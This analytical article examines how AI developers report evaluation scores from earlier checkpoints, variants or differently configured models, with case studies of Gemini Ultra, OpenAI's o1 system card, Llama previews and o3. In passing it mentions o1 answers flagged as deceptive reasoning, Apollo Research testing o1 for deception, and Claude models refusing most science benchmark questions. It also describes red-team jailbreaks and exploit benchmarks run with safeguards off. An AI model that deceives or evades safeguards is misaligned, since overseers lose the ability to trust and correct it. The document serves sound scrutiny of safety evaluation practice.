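# How AI developers report evaluation results from earlier or different versions of a model

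## What a reported score refers to

AI developers usually publish test results when they release a large language model. Some measure capability, meaning how well the model answers exam questions, writes code or operates a computer. Others measure safety, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or how much it could help someone break into a network. Each figure describes one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output) in one test setup. The system that customers receive may differ in either respect, although readers tend to take the figure as a fact about that system.

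### From training run to release

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and often images and audio, from a very large dataset. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answers people prefer. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) describes this sequence for the Gemini 1.0 models. The team took checkpoints from the later stages of pre-training, fine-tuned them on demonstrations, and started reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from the result.

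A checkpoint, which some developers call a snapshot, is a saved state of a model's weights at one point in training. Every large training run produces many checkpoints, because hardware often fails when thousands of chips work together and engineers need a saved copy to resume from. Engineers also train from the same checkpoint with different data or rewards to compare the results. The Gemini Team made two variants from the pre-trained Gemini Ultra, one for Google's chatbot and another for developers who use the model through an API, the interface by which other software calls it. The release version is the set of weights that customers can use or download on launch day, and a variant is a model trained differently from the release version on the same base.

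Developers rarely wait for the release version of a model before they start testing. A multiple-choice benchmark may finish in hours, but experts who probe a model for dangerous knowledge, or red-teamers who attack its safeguards, can need weeks. Their findings may lead the developer to train the model further, which changes the weights they have just tested. A developer that wanted every result to come from the release version would have to freeze the weights, delay the launch until every test finished, and repeat the tests after any fix. When *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported benchmark scores for Gemini Ultra, for example, Google was still completing external red-teaming of the model and refining it with fine-tuning and RLHF.

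Quick tests have the same problem. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, says that the checkpoint, test settings and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch.

Developers sometimes call a checkpoint "near-final" if it received further training before release. The label does not show how much the model changed afterwards, and even a little training can affect its scores. The Gemini Team gave Ultra a hundred extra fine-tuning steps on web extracts that corresponded to the training set of HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense questions. Ultra's accuracy then reached 96.0%, compared with the 87.8% that the team chose to report without that data. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts contained one solved example for the higher score and ten for the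 lower. The example is also extreme because the extra steps directly targeted the benchmark, which ordinary late training should not do.

### Where the figures appear

Most people see these results in a launch post, the developer's public announcement of a model, which usually includes a table comparing its scores with those of rivals. Customers, journalists and investors read these posts, and Forlini points out that topping the leaderboards can win customers and help a company hire engineers, so the developer has good reason to show the model at its best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the company's flagship model, has a note under the tables describing the scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result at any setting for how long the model reasons. The note also says that OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API,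 where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

In a system card, the developer describes a model's safety tests, its safeguards and the risks that remain. Safety researchers, regulators and outside evaluators read it to judge whether the release was justified and to find technical detail that a launch post leaves out. These readers care a great deal whether the developer tested the weights it released, a question that arose over OpenAI's o1 system card in December 2024. For an update or a related model, a developer may issue only an addendum, a short supplement to an earlier card.

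The model card is an older format, a structured sheet for people deciding whether to build on a model. The one for Gemini Ultra has entries for inputs, outputs, training data and known limitations, and it warns against using the model in a product without first assessing that product's risks. Some developers use "model card" for what others call a system card.

### How the tested system can differ from the released one

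The main concern with a mismatch is whether it raises or lowers the score. An overstated capability score makes the product look better than it is. For dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, the incentive reverses, because an understated score makes the model look safer than it is. A weak test setup therefore hurts the developer's marketing somewhat but helps its safety case.

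If the developer tested an earlier checkpoint, the capability score will tend to understate the release version's ability, because further training usually adds skill. Late training can also reduce some skills in exchange for better behaviour or lower running costs, and then the score is too high. A dangerous-capability result from an early checkpoint is likely to be too low, which is the more worrying error. Results on behaviour often make the release version look worse than it is, because much of the work on behaviour comes late. The Gemini Team compared the finished API variant of Gemini Pro with a version that had received no training aimed at factual accuracy. Human raters found errors in 3.8% of the finished model's answers and 6.7% of the other version's. On questions with no valid answer, the finished model held back as it should have 69.3% of the time, while the version without that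 training never did. But late training can sometimes worsen behaviour, for example when making a model more helpful weakens its refusals.

Testing another variant can greatly inflate a capability score, because a developer can tune a variant for one kind of task or audience. Google's AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests, used a version of Gemini Pro tuned on contest problems and a massive search over candidate programs. Google estimated that it performed better than 85% of contest entrants. Pichai and Hassabis said that this was a specialised version. Without that statement, readers would have credited the result to the ordinary model, which could not be expected to match it.

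When testing for dangerous capabilities, developers often deliberately use a helpful-only variant, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing. A refusal looks like a failure in the results even if the model knows the answer, and anyone who later bypasses the refusals can use the capability that the test missed. A developer who tests the refusing model and reads refusals as inability therefore underestimates the danger. A helpful-only variant's score will generally exceed what the release version does for an ordinary user, which is a more cautious error. Refusals also complicated OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. OpenAI left the Claude models out of three science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions.

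Even with identical weights, the configuration can differ. This covers everything set around the weights in a test: reasoning effort, number of attempts, system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), tools, safeguards and harness. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that feeds tasks to a model, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. Its effect can be enormous. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI obtained 38.3% from the same model by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off. (GPT-6 Astra later received two scores on the same benchmark, 99.9% and about 63%, again from different harnesses.)

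François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, considered the higher figure legitimate. He objected to harnesses built for the test, but he accepted general-purpose settings that any API customer can switch on, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. This seems sensible, because a generous configuration overstates the product only to the extent that customers cannot use it or would not pay for it.

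In a dangerous-capability test, by contrast, a careful tester wants a generous configuration, because short time limits and poor tools hide what a model could do for a determined attacker. OpenAI removed a six-hour limit when it ran Astra on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also switched off its production safeguards for ExploitBench, a similar test, on which Astra scored 100%. The version customers received at launch refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits. The 100% is the right kind of figure for estimating the harm the weights could do. But OpenAI also listed it among Astra's achievements in the opening paragraph of the launch post, and it was far too high as a description of what a customer could get that day.

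Safeguards also affect results on behaviour. On OpenAI's internal benchmark for safe computer use, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% alone and 4.3% with AutoReview, a safeguard that can deny an agent's actions. The lower figure may describe OpenAI's own product fairly, but it overstates the model's safety when a customer runs it without AutoReview.

A reported score may also come from more than one model, or from a different version of the model than the column heading names. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of health questions, it used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback, meaning that Opus answered when Fable refused or was blocked. The 58.1% in the Fable column is therefore the score of the two models together. For two benchmarks, the Fable scores in OpenAI's tables came from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

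Finally, a score can be accurate at launch and become wrong later, because the developer updates the model without changing its name. xAI's launch post *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) said that training was continuing and that frequent updates were planned over the following months. After such updates, an old capability score will usually be too low, unless an update made the model cheaper to run at some loss of quality. Relying on old safety results is riskier, because the model may have gained dangerous skills or become less likely to refuse harmful requests since the tests, and the published results would then give false reassurance. One name can also cover two versions at the same time. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its tables differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

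### A worked example: Gemini Ultra on MMLU

On 6 December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest of its Gemini 1.0 models, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Google reported a score of 90.0%, just above the experts' 89.8%. On its Gemini web page, it compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and noted in small print that evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

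The testing techniques were very different. GPT-4's figure came from a five-shot test, in which the prompt contains five solved examples and the model gives one answer. For Ultra, Google used a new method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts. Otherwise, the testers ignore all 32 and use the model's most likely answer without written reasoning. The idea is that when the 32 answers disagree too much, a vote can be less accurate than that single answer. The Gemini Team chose the agreement threshold separately for each model, using a portion of the questions set aside for validation.

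The Gemini Team's technical report has the figures for a like-for-like comparison:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Single most likely answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| 32 reasoned answers, no routing | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 points |
| 32 reasoned answers, with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 points |

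GPT-4 scores higher than Ultra under three of the four methods, all except the one that Google proposed. With routing, Ultra scored six points higher than with its single most likely answer. GPT-4 gained about three points, but it gained the same amount from the 32 reasoned answers without routing. Google advertised a gap of 3.6 points, which is wider than Ultra's lead under Google's own method.

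Google did apply its method to both models, and its main results table included the five-shot scores for both. But the comparison was flawed because it matched one model's result under its best method with the other's under the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed at the time that Ultra trailed on the five-shot test. He also wondered when Google would build the sampling method into its products, which is a fair question because chatbot users ordinarily get one answer to each question.

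The weights also differed from those of the eventual product. Google planned to refine Ultra further and offer it to developers early the next year. The Gemini Team marked Ultra's results as coming from a post-trained model on only two of the text benchmarks, one for coding and one for translation, which suggests that the MMLU score came from the pre-trained model. People who used Bard, Google's chatbot, on launch day got a fine-tuned version of the smaller Gemini Pro, for which the team reported a five-shot MMLU score of 71.8%.

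In February 2025, xAI reported that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, using the most frequent of 64 answers to each problem. According to Inside Telecom's *xAI's Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*, xAI's chart left out the 64-answer score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, so readers saw Grok 3's score from 64 answers per problem beside o3-mini-high's score from one.

Reasoning effort can similarly decide how models rank in more recent comparisons. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used composite index at its maximum effort setting, but that it tied with its rivals at 62 when run at the setting he considered more reasonable.

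## From model cards to the o1 system card, 2019 to December 2024

The practice of publishing a standard document with each model goes back to the model card, which researchers, almost all at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model they release. They had much smaller models in mind than today's chatbots, and their worked examples cover a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that rates how toxic an online comment is. They worried mainly that an average score can hide poor results for particular groups of people, so most of the template concerns how to break results down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type.

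The template also has entries for the model's date and version. Under the date, the developer states when it built the model, which helps readers work out what techniques and data were available at the time. Under the version, the developer identifies the version and states how it differs from previous ones. Mitchell and colleagues expected readers to use this entry to check whether they had the latest model, match known bugs to the right version and compare models.

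However, the template has no entry for which version produced the test results. It seems designed for developers who test the model they release, which was reasonable for a small classifier that a team could quickly test again. One of the two example cards, for Perspective API's toxicity classifier, does report results from more than one version. The first version performed poorly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The developers then worked on the bias, and the card shows results for version 1 next to those for version 5, the latest at the time, so readers can see how much changed. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release.

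"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) cautioned that a card is only as accurate as its creators make it. It said cards were unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not, and therefore recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

The format spread widely, though many cards are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of about two million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, found that 67% had a card and that half of the cards had about 238 words or fewer. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still includes an entry for the model's version and how it differs from other versions.

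### Several versions in OpenAI's early system cards

The version entry is harder to fill in for a large language model, because the developer tests many checkpoints before releasing one. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 compared the launched version with an early one that had been trained to follow instructions but had few safety measures. It labelled the two separately, so readers could see what the safety training had achieved. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers a succession of checkpoints, from early ones still in development to release candidates, and listed the testing phases in the system card.

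In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before they answer. According to the models' system card (OpenAI, 2024), red-teamers worked on various snapshots from early August to mid-September. The red-teamers wrote most of their jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, against earlier versions. OpenAI then ran the same prompts on o1-preview and GPT-4o. It reported that o1-preview generally resisted them better than GPT-4o did, and better than its own earlier versions in most categories.

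Rerunning old attacks is better than carrying over old results, because the new figures describe the newer version. But the comparison with earlier versions overstates the newer one's improvement. Testers keep the prompts that work on the model they are testing, and a later version will resist some of these simply because it is different. An attacker with several weeks to work on the later version would look for prompts that work on it. The comparison with GPT-4o is more convincing, because the testers wrote the prompts for neither GPT-4o nor the newer version.

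OpenAI also tested o1-preview's persuasive ability in September, using a near-final checkpoint. It mentioned this three months later in a note in the o1 system card, which included new persuasion results from the o1-preview checkpoint it had deployed.

### Which versions of o1 OpenAI tested

OpenAI released the full o1 model on 5 December 2024 and published its system card as a PDF the same day (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI wrote in the card that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models" and that figures for the production model might vary slightly. It had used almost the same sentence in the September card.

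OpenAI was more specific at the start of the results for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing catastrophic risks, where it wrote that the o1 it had tested was a "near-final, post-mitigation model". Post-mitigation means that the model had received the safety training needed for launch. OpenAI also tested a pre-mitigation variant without that training. It did not name the near-final checkpoint in the main text, or explain how it differed from the release version.

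The web version of the card has a section called "Scope of testing" that is missing from the PDF. In a footnote, OpenAI (2024) dates this section to 19 December, two weeks after the launch. The date at the top of the page is still 5 December, so anyone who skips the footnotes will probably think the section was there from the start.

The added section names two checkpoints. OpenAI says it ran its safety evaluations, which cover refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias, on "o1-dec5-release", along with the chain-of-thought safety tests and the multilingual tests. External red-teaming and the preparedness evaluations used "o1-near-final-checkpoint". Between the two, OpenAI had improved how well the model followed instructions and kept to a requested format. It described these as incremental post-training improvements on the same base model and said it had "determined that prior frontier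 testing results are applicable". The section has no scores to support this, although a single test on both checkpoints would have given readers some idea of the difference.

Even with this addition, the account of what OpenAI tested is incomplete. Red-teamers used various snapshots of o1 from October to early December, and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had "an earlier checkpoint". In transcripts from Apollo Research, which tested o1 for deceptive behaviour, the model has a third name, "o1-redteam". American and British government institutes tested "a version" of o1, but OpenAI left their results out of the card.

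The chain-of-thought section does not fit the stated scope either. To check the summaries of o1's reasoning that ChatGPT users see, OpenAI prompted o1-preview, explaining that both models used the same summariser. It also says that its test for deceptive reasoning used answers from o1-preview. That statement may be left over from the September card, because the share of answers flagged as deceptive is now 0.17%, compared with 0.79% in September.

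OpenAI changed at least one result as well. StrongReject is a jailbreak benchmark that measures how safely a model responds to the most effective tenth of attack techniques for each prompt. In the PDF, o1 scored 0.72 and o1-preview 0.84, which suggests the new model was easier to jailbreak. On the web page, o1 still has 0.72 but o1-preview has 0.66, so the new model appears safer. The footnotes don't explain the change, but OpenAI may have corrected an error or tested a different checkpoint of o1-preview.

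On 19 December, OpenAI added the section on scope, which identified the 5 December version of o1 as the model the card covers. According to a footnote, an improved version had come out on 17 December, and the card does not cover it. OpenAI announced the first scores for o3 the day after it added the section.

### Results on which o1 scored below o1-preview

Readers noticed the problem because o1, the finished model, had lower scores than its preview on several preparedness tests:

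| Test | o1, near-final checkpoint | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 46% | 50% |
| Hacking challenges, university level | 13% | 25% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 13% | 16% |
| MLE-bench, ten attempts | about 24% | 37% |
| BioLP-Bench | 33–34% | 36% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.9% | 41.3% |

In the hacking challenges, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. OpenAI gave it 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and the score is the share in which the model earns at least a bronze medal. BioLP-Bench tests knowledge of biological laboratory protocols. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, the difference is too small to matter.

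OpenAI attributed o1-preview's higher score on the hacking challenges largely to its better instruction-following. But OpenAI says it also improved instruction-following between the near-final checkpoint and the release, which makes the checkpoint's low score less reassuring. If the checkpoint did badly because it misread instructions, the release version would probably have done better. A cautious reader would assume that customers received a model at least as good at hacking as o1-preview, and would treat the 13% as too low.

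The multilingual results offer some support for this. OpenAI ran those tests on the release version, and o1 beat o1-preview in all 15 languages, scoring 92.3% against 90.8% in English. But the tests are multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would carry out a long task with tools.

### The dispute

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) collected the first reactions. Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, pointed out that o1 was worse than its preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or reduced its thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. He said that the released o1 should be better than the checkpoint used for the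 MLE-bench scores, and that he was not entirely sure why OpenAI had failed to communicate this better.

Mowshowitz had already written a draft about the card when he found this out, and he had to rewrite it. He thought OpenAI had tested the wrong model and had not told readers which model it tested. In his view, a card labelled as o1's and published alongside o1 should have established whether o1 was safe to release. He also objected that the tests did not appear to cover o1 pro, a more expensive version that uses more computation on each answer. He sent OpenAI his draft and asked which results reflected the released model, but had received no substantive answer by 13 December.

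Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that the refusal and jailbreak tests had also used an old checkpoint. OpenAI later said that it had run them on the release version, so an unfinished model cannot explain the small declines in those results. On OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, for example, the released o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 93.4% for o1-preview. He also wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although OpenAI had said in the launch PDF that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint. These mistakes partly support his complaint about communication, since a careful reader who spent hours on the card still could not tell which model most of the figures described.

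Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI had not got the best performance out of the checkpoint it did test. Getting the best performance from a model is called elicitation, and it includes choosing suitable prompts, tools and scaffolding. He found many of o1's preparedness scores so low that he would not have trusted them even as a measure of the weaker checkpoint.

METR's results, which OpenAI summarised in the card, suggest that he had a point. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than a public model on METR's tasks. After METR adapted the scaffold slightly, for instance by letting the model choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than the best public model had done with the simple scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were likely to be spurious, such as when the model used its tools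 incorrectly. These failures show a mismatch between the model and the test setup, and might disappear after some training in following instructions.

OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that readers should treat the preparedness results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompts, further fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. Mowshowitz replied that a decision to release a model requires an upper bound. Although a lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, testers cannot use it to show that a model is safe unless they also have reason to believe the true figure is not much higher.

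roon's defence was that the tests had a different purpose. In a reply that Mowshowitz attributes to him, he said that preparedness evaluations serve to certify that models are not dangerous, rather than to show off their capabilities. He added that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards than before.

A certificate does not need an exact score. An engineer confirming that a bridge can carry ten tonnes does not need to know whether it would collapse at forty or fifty, but does have to test the bridge that people will drive on, or show that any difference between it and the tested bridge cannot matter. Similarly, a low score on a weaker model could provide assurance about a stronger one, but only under certain conditions.

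### When a low score on an earlier checkpoint is enough

Suppose that an earlier checkpoint scores *s* on a test, and that a model becomes dangerous at a score of *d*. Better elicitation would have added up to *e* points to the checkpoint's score, and the training between the test and the release adds up to *g* points. The release version can then reach at most *s* + *e* + *g*. The old result shows that the release version is safe, as far as that test can show it, only if

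*s* + *e* + *g* < *d*.

The developer therefore needs a credible upper limit for both *e* and *g*, and a test whose score reflects the danger. It also needs to know *d*, which is often the hardest part. OpenAI judged that o1's hacking results did not meet its threshold for medium risk, but it gave no number for that threshold alongside the results, so outsiders cannot calculate how far below the threshold the results fell.

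One solution is a safety buffer. The developer sets an alarm threshold far enough below *d* that the gap exceeds any plausible sum of *e* and *g*. A checkpoint that stays under the alarm threshold can then be trained a little more without a complete new round of tests. METR uses a cautious threshold of this kind in a template for developers' safety frameworks, with blanks for the scores. To count as below the threshold, a model must score under a cutoff on every listed benchmark, and the developer sets each cutoff significantly below the scores of human experts and reference models. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, the template gives 79% as the score of human experts. If a developer set the cutoff at 50%, a checkpoint that scored 45% would still have to gain 34 points to match the experts.

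But a low threshold produces false alarms. The same template lists o1-preview at 73.1%, so the model would have crossed a 50% threshold. The developer would then have to run more expensive tests or add safeguards, even if the model later turned out to be harmless. A buffer also fails if late training improves the model more than expected, and is least useful for a model already close to the threshold.

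How well this argument works for o1 depends on the type of risk. OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and it could release a model whose post-mitigation risk was medium or below. It rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low, so the rules would have blocked the release version only if it was at least two levels more dangerous than the tested checkpoint. OpenAI's definition of high risk involves finding and exploiting valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or carrying out a whole attack from a detailed strategy. Better instruction-following could plausibly have doubled a score of 13%, but it would hardly have given the model those abilities. So on cybersecurity, roon's defence holds for the decision to release o1.

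The margin was smaller for biological and chemical weapons, because OpenAI had already rated that risk as medium. The near-final checkpoint scored 33–34% on BioLP-Bench, only about five points below the experts' average of 38.4%. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge related to biological threats, it scored above the median expert. On both tests, it would have exceeded a threshold set well below expert level.

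The better evidence comes from specialists who tested whether the pre-mitigation variant could help them design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios as medium risk, 12 as low and none as high. An expert can usually rephrase a request that a model has misunderstood, so weak instruction-following probably distorted these results less than it did the automated ones.

The ratings are more doubtful than the decision to release. OpenAI rated o1 as low risk for autonomy, its category for models that can act and acquire resources by themselves. Yet one of its criteria for medium risk was the ability to carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small repository with basic scaffolding. A model that fixes 40.9% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified arguably comes close to that. Mowshowitz thought the true rating could well be medium in more categories, though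 he would have been surprised by high. The rating matters even when it does not stop a release, because OpenAI concentrated its additional safeguards on the two categories it had rated as medium. Mowshowitz was more concerned that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a high-risk model as medium.

OpenAI could have removed much of this uncertainty with moderate effort. The hacking challenges are automated, so OpenAI could have rerun them on the release version and published both scores, which would have given at least a rough estimate of *g*. Work with outside experts takes a long time to repeat. In one biology exercise, six experts used o1 over the course of a week. A shortage of time is therefore a reasonable excuse for carrying over the experts' findings, but a weaker one for carrying over the hacking results, which looked strangest.

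### What OpenAI had promised in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which was in force when o1 came out, did not explicitly promise to test the exact release version. For pre-mitigation risk, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, as often as necessary to catch "any non-trivial capability change". This included testing whenever effective compute (roughly, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. OpenAI also promised to test variants fine-tuned for a particular misuse, and to run the same evaluations on models with their safety measures in place. When it announced the framework, it said it would evaluate "all our frontier models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*).

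The framework also had something like a safety buffer, since its limits on release and further development applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a risk level, as well as when a test showed that it had. This was sensible because it gave the company time to prepare safeguards. But the rule about compute would not have covered the late changes to o1, because post-training can improve a model noticeably with little additional compute. For such changes, the promise depended on what OpenAI considered non-trivial.

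OpenAI called the changes to o1 incremental, but its employee roon said that he had found the released model remarkably better than o1-preview at programming, and that it was better "in every meaningful way". If that was also true of hacking, the score on the university-level challenges must have risen from 13% to more than 25%, which is hard to call trivial. If the improvement was smaller, the released model may still have been worse than o1-preview at some of these tasks, and roon's claim was too strong. OpenAI published no scores that would settle the question.

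On a strict reading, OpenAI probably kept its promise, since it tested o1 during training and again shortly before launch, with safety measures in place. It was less faithful to the framework's purpose, which was to base release decisions on evidence about the model in question. The framework provided for independent audits of the evaluations, but only on a schedule set by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or at the request of the company's leadership or board. OpenAI could therefore decide for itself whether the old results still applied. It issued a second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025.

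## Scores announced before the model was finished, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI published the o1 system card on the day it released the full model. Developers also announce scores weeks or months before release, sometimes while they are still training the model, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in December 2023. An early announcement attracts attention and gives customers time to plan. But readers should treat early scores as forecasts, because outsiders cannot check them and the developer may change the model considerably before anyone can use it.

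### Llama 3 400B and Llama 4 Behemoth

On 18 April 2024, Meta released two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the same launch post, Meta (2024) gave scores for a third model with more than 400 billion parameters, which it was still training. It called the scores a "sneak preview", and said that they came from an early checkpoint and that the two released models did not have these capabilities. Prompt Engineering Guide's *Llama 3* dates the checkpoint to 15 April, three days before the post.

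Readers immediately compared the unfinished model with finished ones. *Claims about claims (it’s happening)* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted Matt Shumer as writing that the 400B model was "on par with Claude 3 Opus", then Anthropic's most capable model, and that an open model better than Opus would soon follow.

Figures that Anthropic published two months later, in its June 2024 *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, support the first of these claims. The addendum compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with rival models, including Llama 3 400B. On the six benchmarks with scores for both Opus and the Llama checkpoint, Opus led on five, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, and the Llama checkpoint led by 0.4 points on DROP, a reading comprehension test. Gaps this small mean little because the prompts differed on some of the tests.

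Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the Llama checkpoint on all six benchmarks, by as much as 13.3 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Anthropic was comparing a finished product with a two-month-old checkpoint of an unfinished one, which could have misled readers. But it stated in a footnote that the Llama results came from the 15 April 2024 checkpoint, and cited Meta's post. It also explained there that two of the scores came from the pre-trained model and the other four from the Instruct version, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table also gave the number of solved examples in the prompts, sometimes under each score and sometimes once for a whole row.

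This footnote labels a rival's early result well in only two sentences. Its one weakness is that it does not mention that Meta was still training the model, so readers had to know this already or look up the reference. Meta released the finished model, with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024, the date of its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). After that, readers of Anthropic's table could tell from the footnote that the Llama column was out of date.

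A year later, Meta did the same with a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion parameters. When it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it also published scores for an early version of Behemoth, which it was still training. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the early version beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several benchmarks but trailed o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

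Meta gave no release date for Behemoth and does not appear to have ever released it. Outsiders could test the large Llama 3 model three months after its preview, but they have had no such chance with Behemoth, so its scores remain Meta's word alone. The scores were still useful to Meta in April 2025, because it had trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs and could present the smaller model as the pupil of a very strong one. (Maverick's own leaderboard score came from a variant that Meta had not released.)

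### What OpenAI announced for o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, in a livestream. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was announcing the model but not yet launching it, and that safety researchers could apply to test it. OpenAI planned to release the smaller o3-mini around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards. Customers got o3 on 16 April 2025, almost four months after the announcement.

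FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and a typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours. In Coconote's transcript of the livestream, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, says that every existing model scored below 2% and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". He was referring to test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, which grows with longer reasoning or more attempts.

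The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact figure from OpenAI's chart as 25.2%. But o3's bar was dark up to about 7% and light above that, and OpenAI did not explain the two shades. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* took the dark part to be o3's best answer from six attempts and the light part its best from a thousand. This guess may come from the similar settings OpenAI used that month on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Others thought the dark part showed a single attempt. Later in the livestream, a researcher presenting o3-mini apparently described the solid bars in one of his charts as single-attempt scores, which fits the single-attempt reading.

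Whichever reading is right, most of o3's advertised lead came from extra compute. If the 2% for earlier models came from an ordinary test, the comparison had the same flaw as Google's MMLU comparison a year earlier. Chen mentioned the aggressive settings, but anyone who saw only the two headline numbers would have thought o3 scored twelve times as high as its predecessors under equal conditions.

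### Why Epoch AI measured 10%

Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released o3 and published its results on 18 April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 scored about 10% and that the smaller o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o3, scored 15% to 19%. She wrote that o3 had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated, and pointed out that both the model and the test could have changed since December. Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it was not involved in OpenAI's tests, and suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems.

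The set of problems did change. Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems in an edition dated 28 February 2025. A thread from December, quoted in *o3 oh my*, gives OpenAI's edition as that of 26 November 2024, which had 180 problems. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means that o3 solved about 45. Suppose that all 180 are among the later 290, and that o3 would have failed every one of the 110 new problems. It would then have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The new edition could therefore explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, even on this extreme assumption. (In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so later scores are not comparable with either figure.)

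Compute could easily explain the rest. FrontierMath answers are often large numbers or complicated expressions, so two wrong attempts will rarely give the same answer. If a model attempts a problem 100 times, finds the right answer 20 times and gives 80 different wrong ones, a single attempt has a one in five chance of success, but choosing the most common answer gives the right one. OpenAI has not said how it chose o3's final answers, but a method of this kind could raise a score from 7% to 25% without changing the weights.

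Epoch tested models under much tighter limits. Its harness lets a model reason, run Python code and submit one answer, within a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limit is now a million tokens per problem. Epoch raised it tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens, which implies that the limit was about 100,000 when Epoch tested o3.

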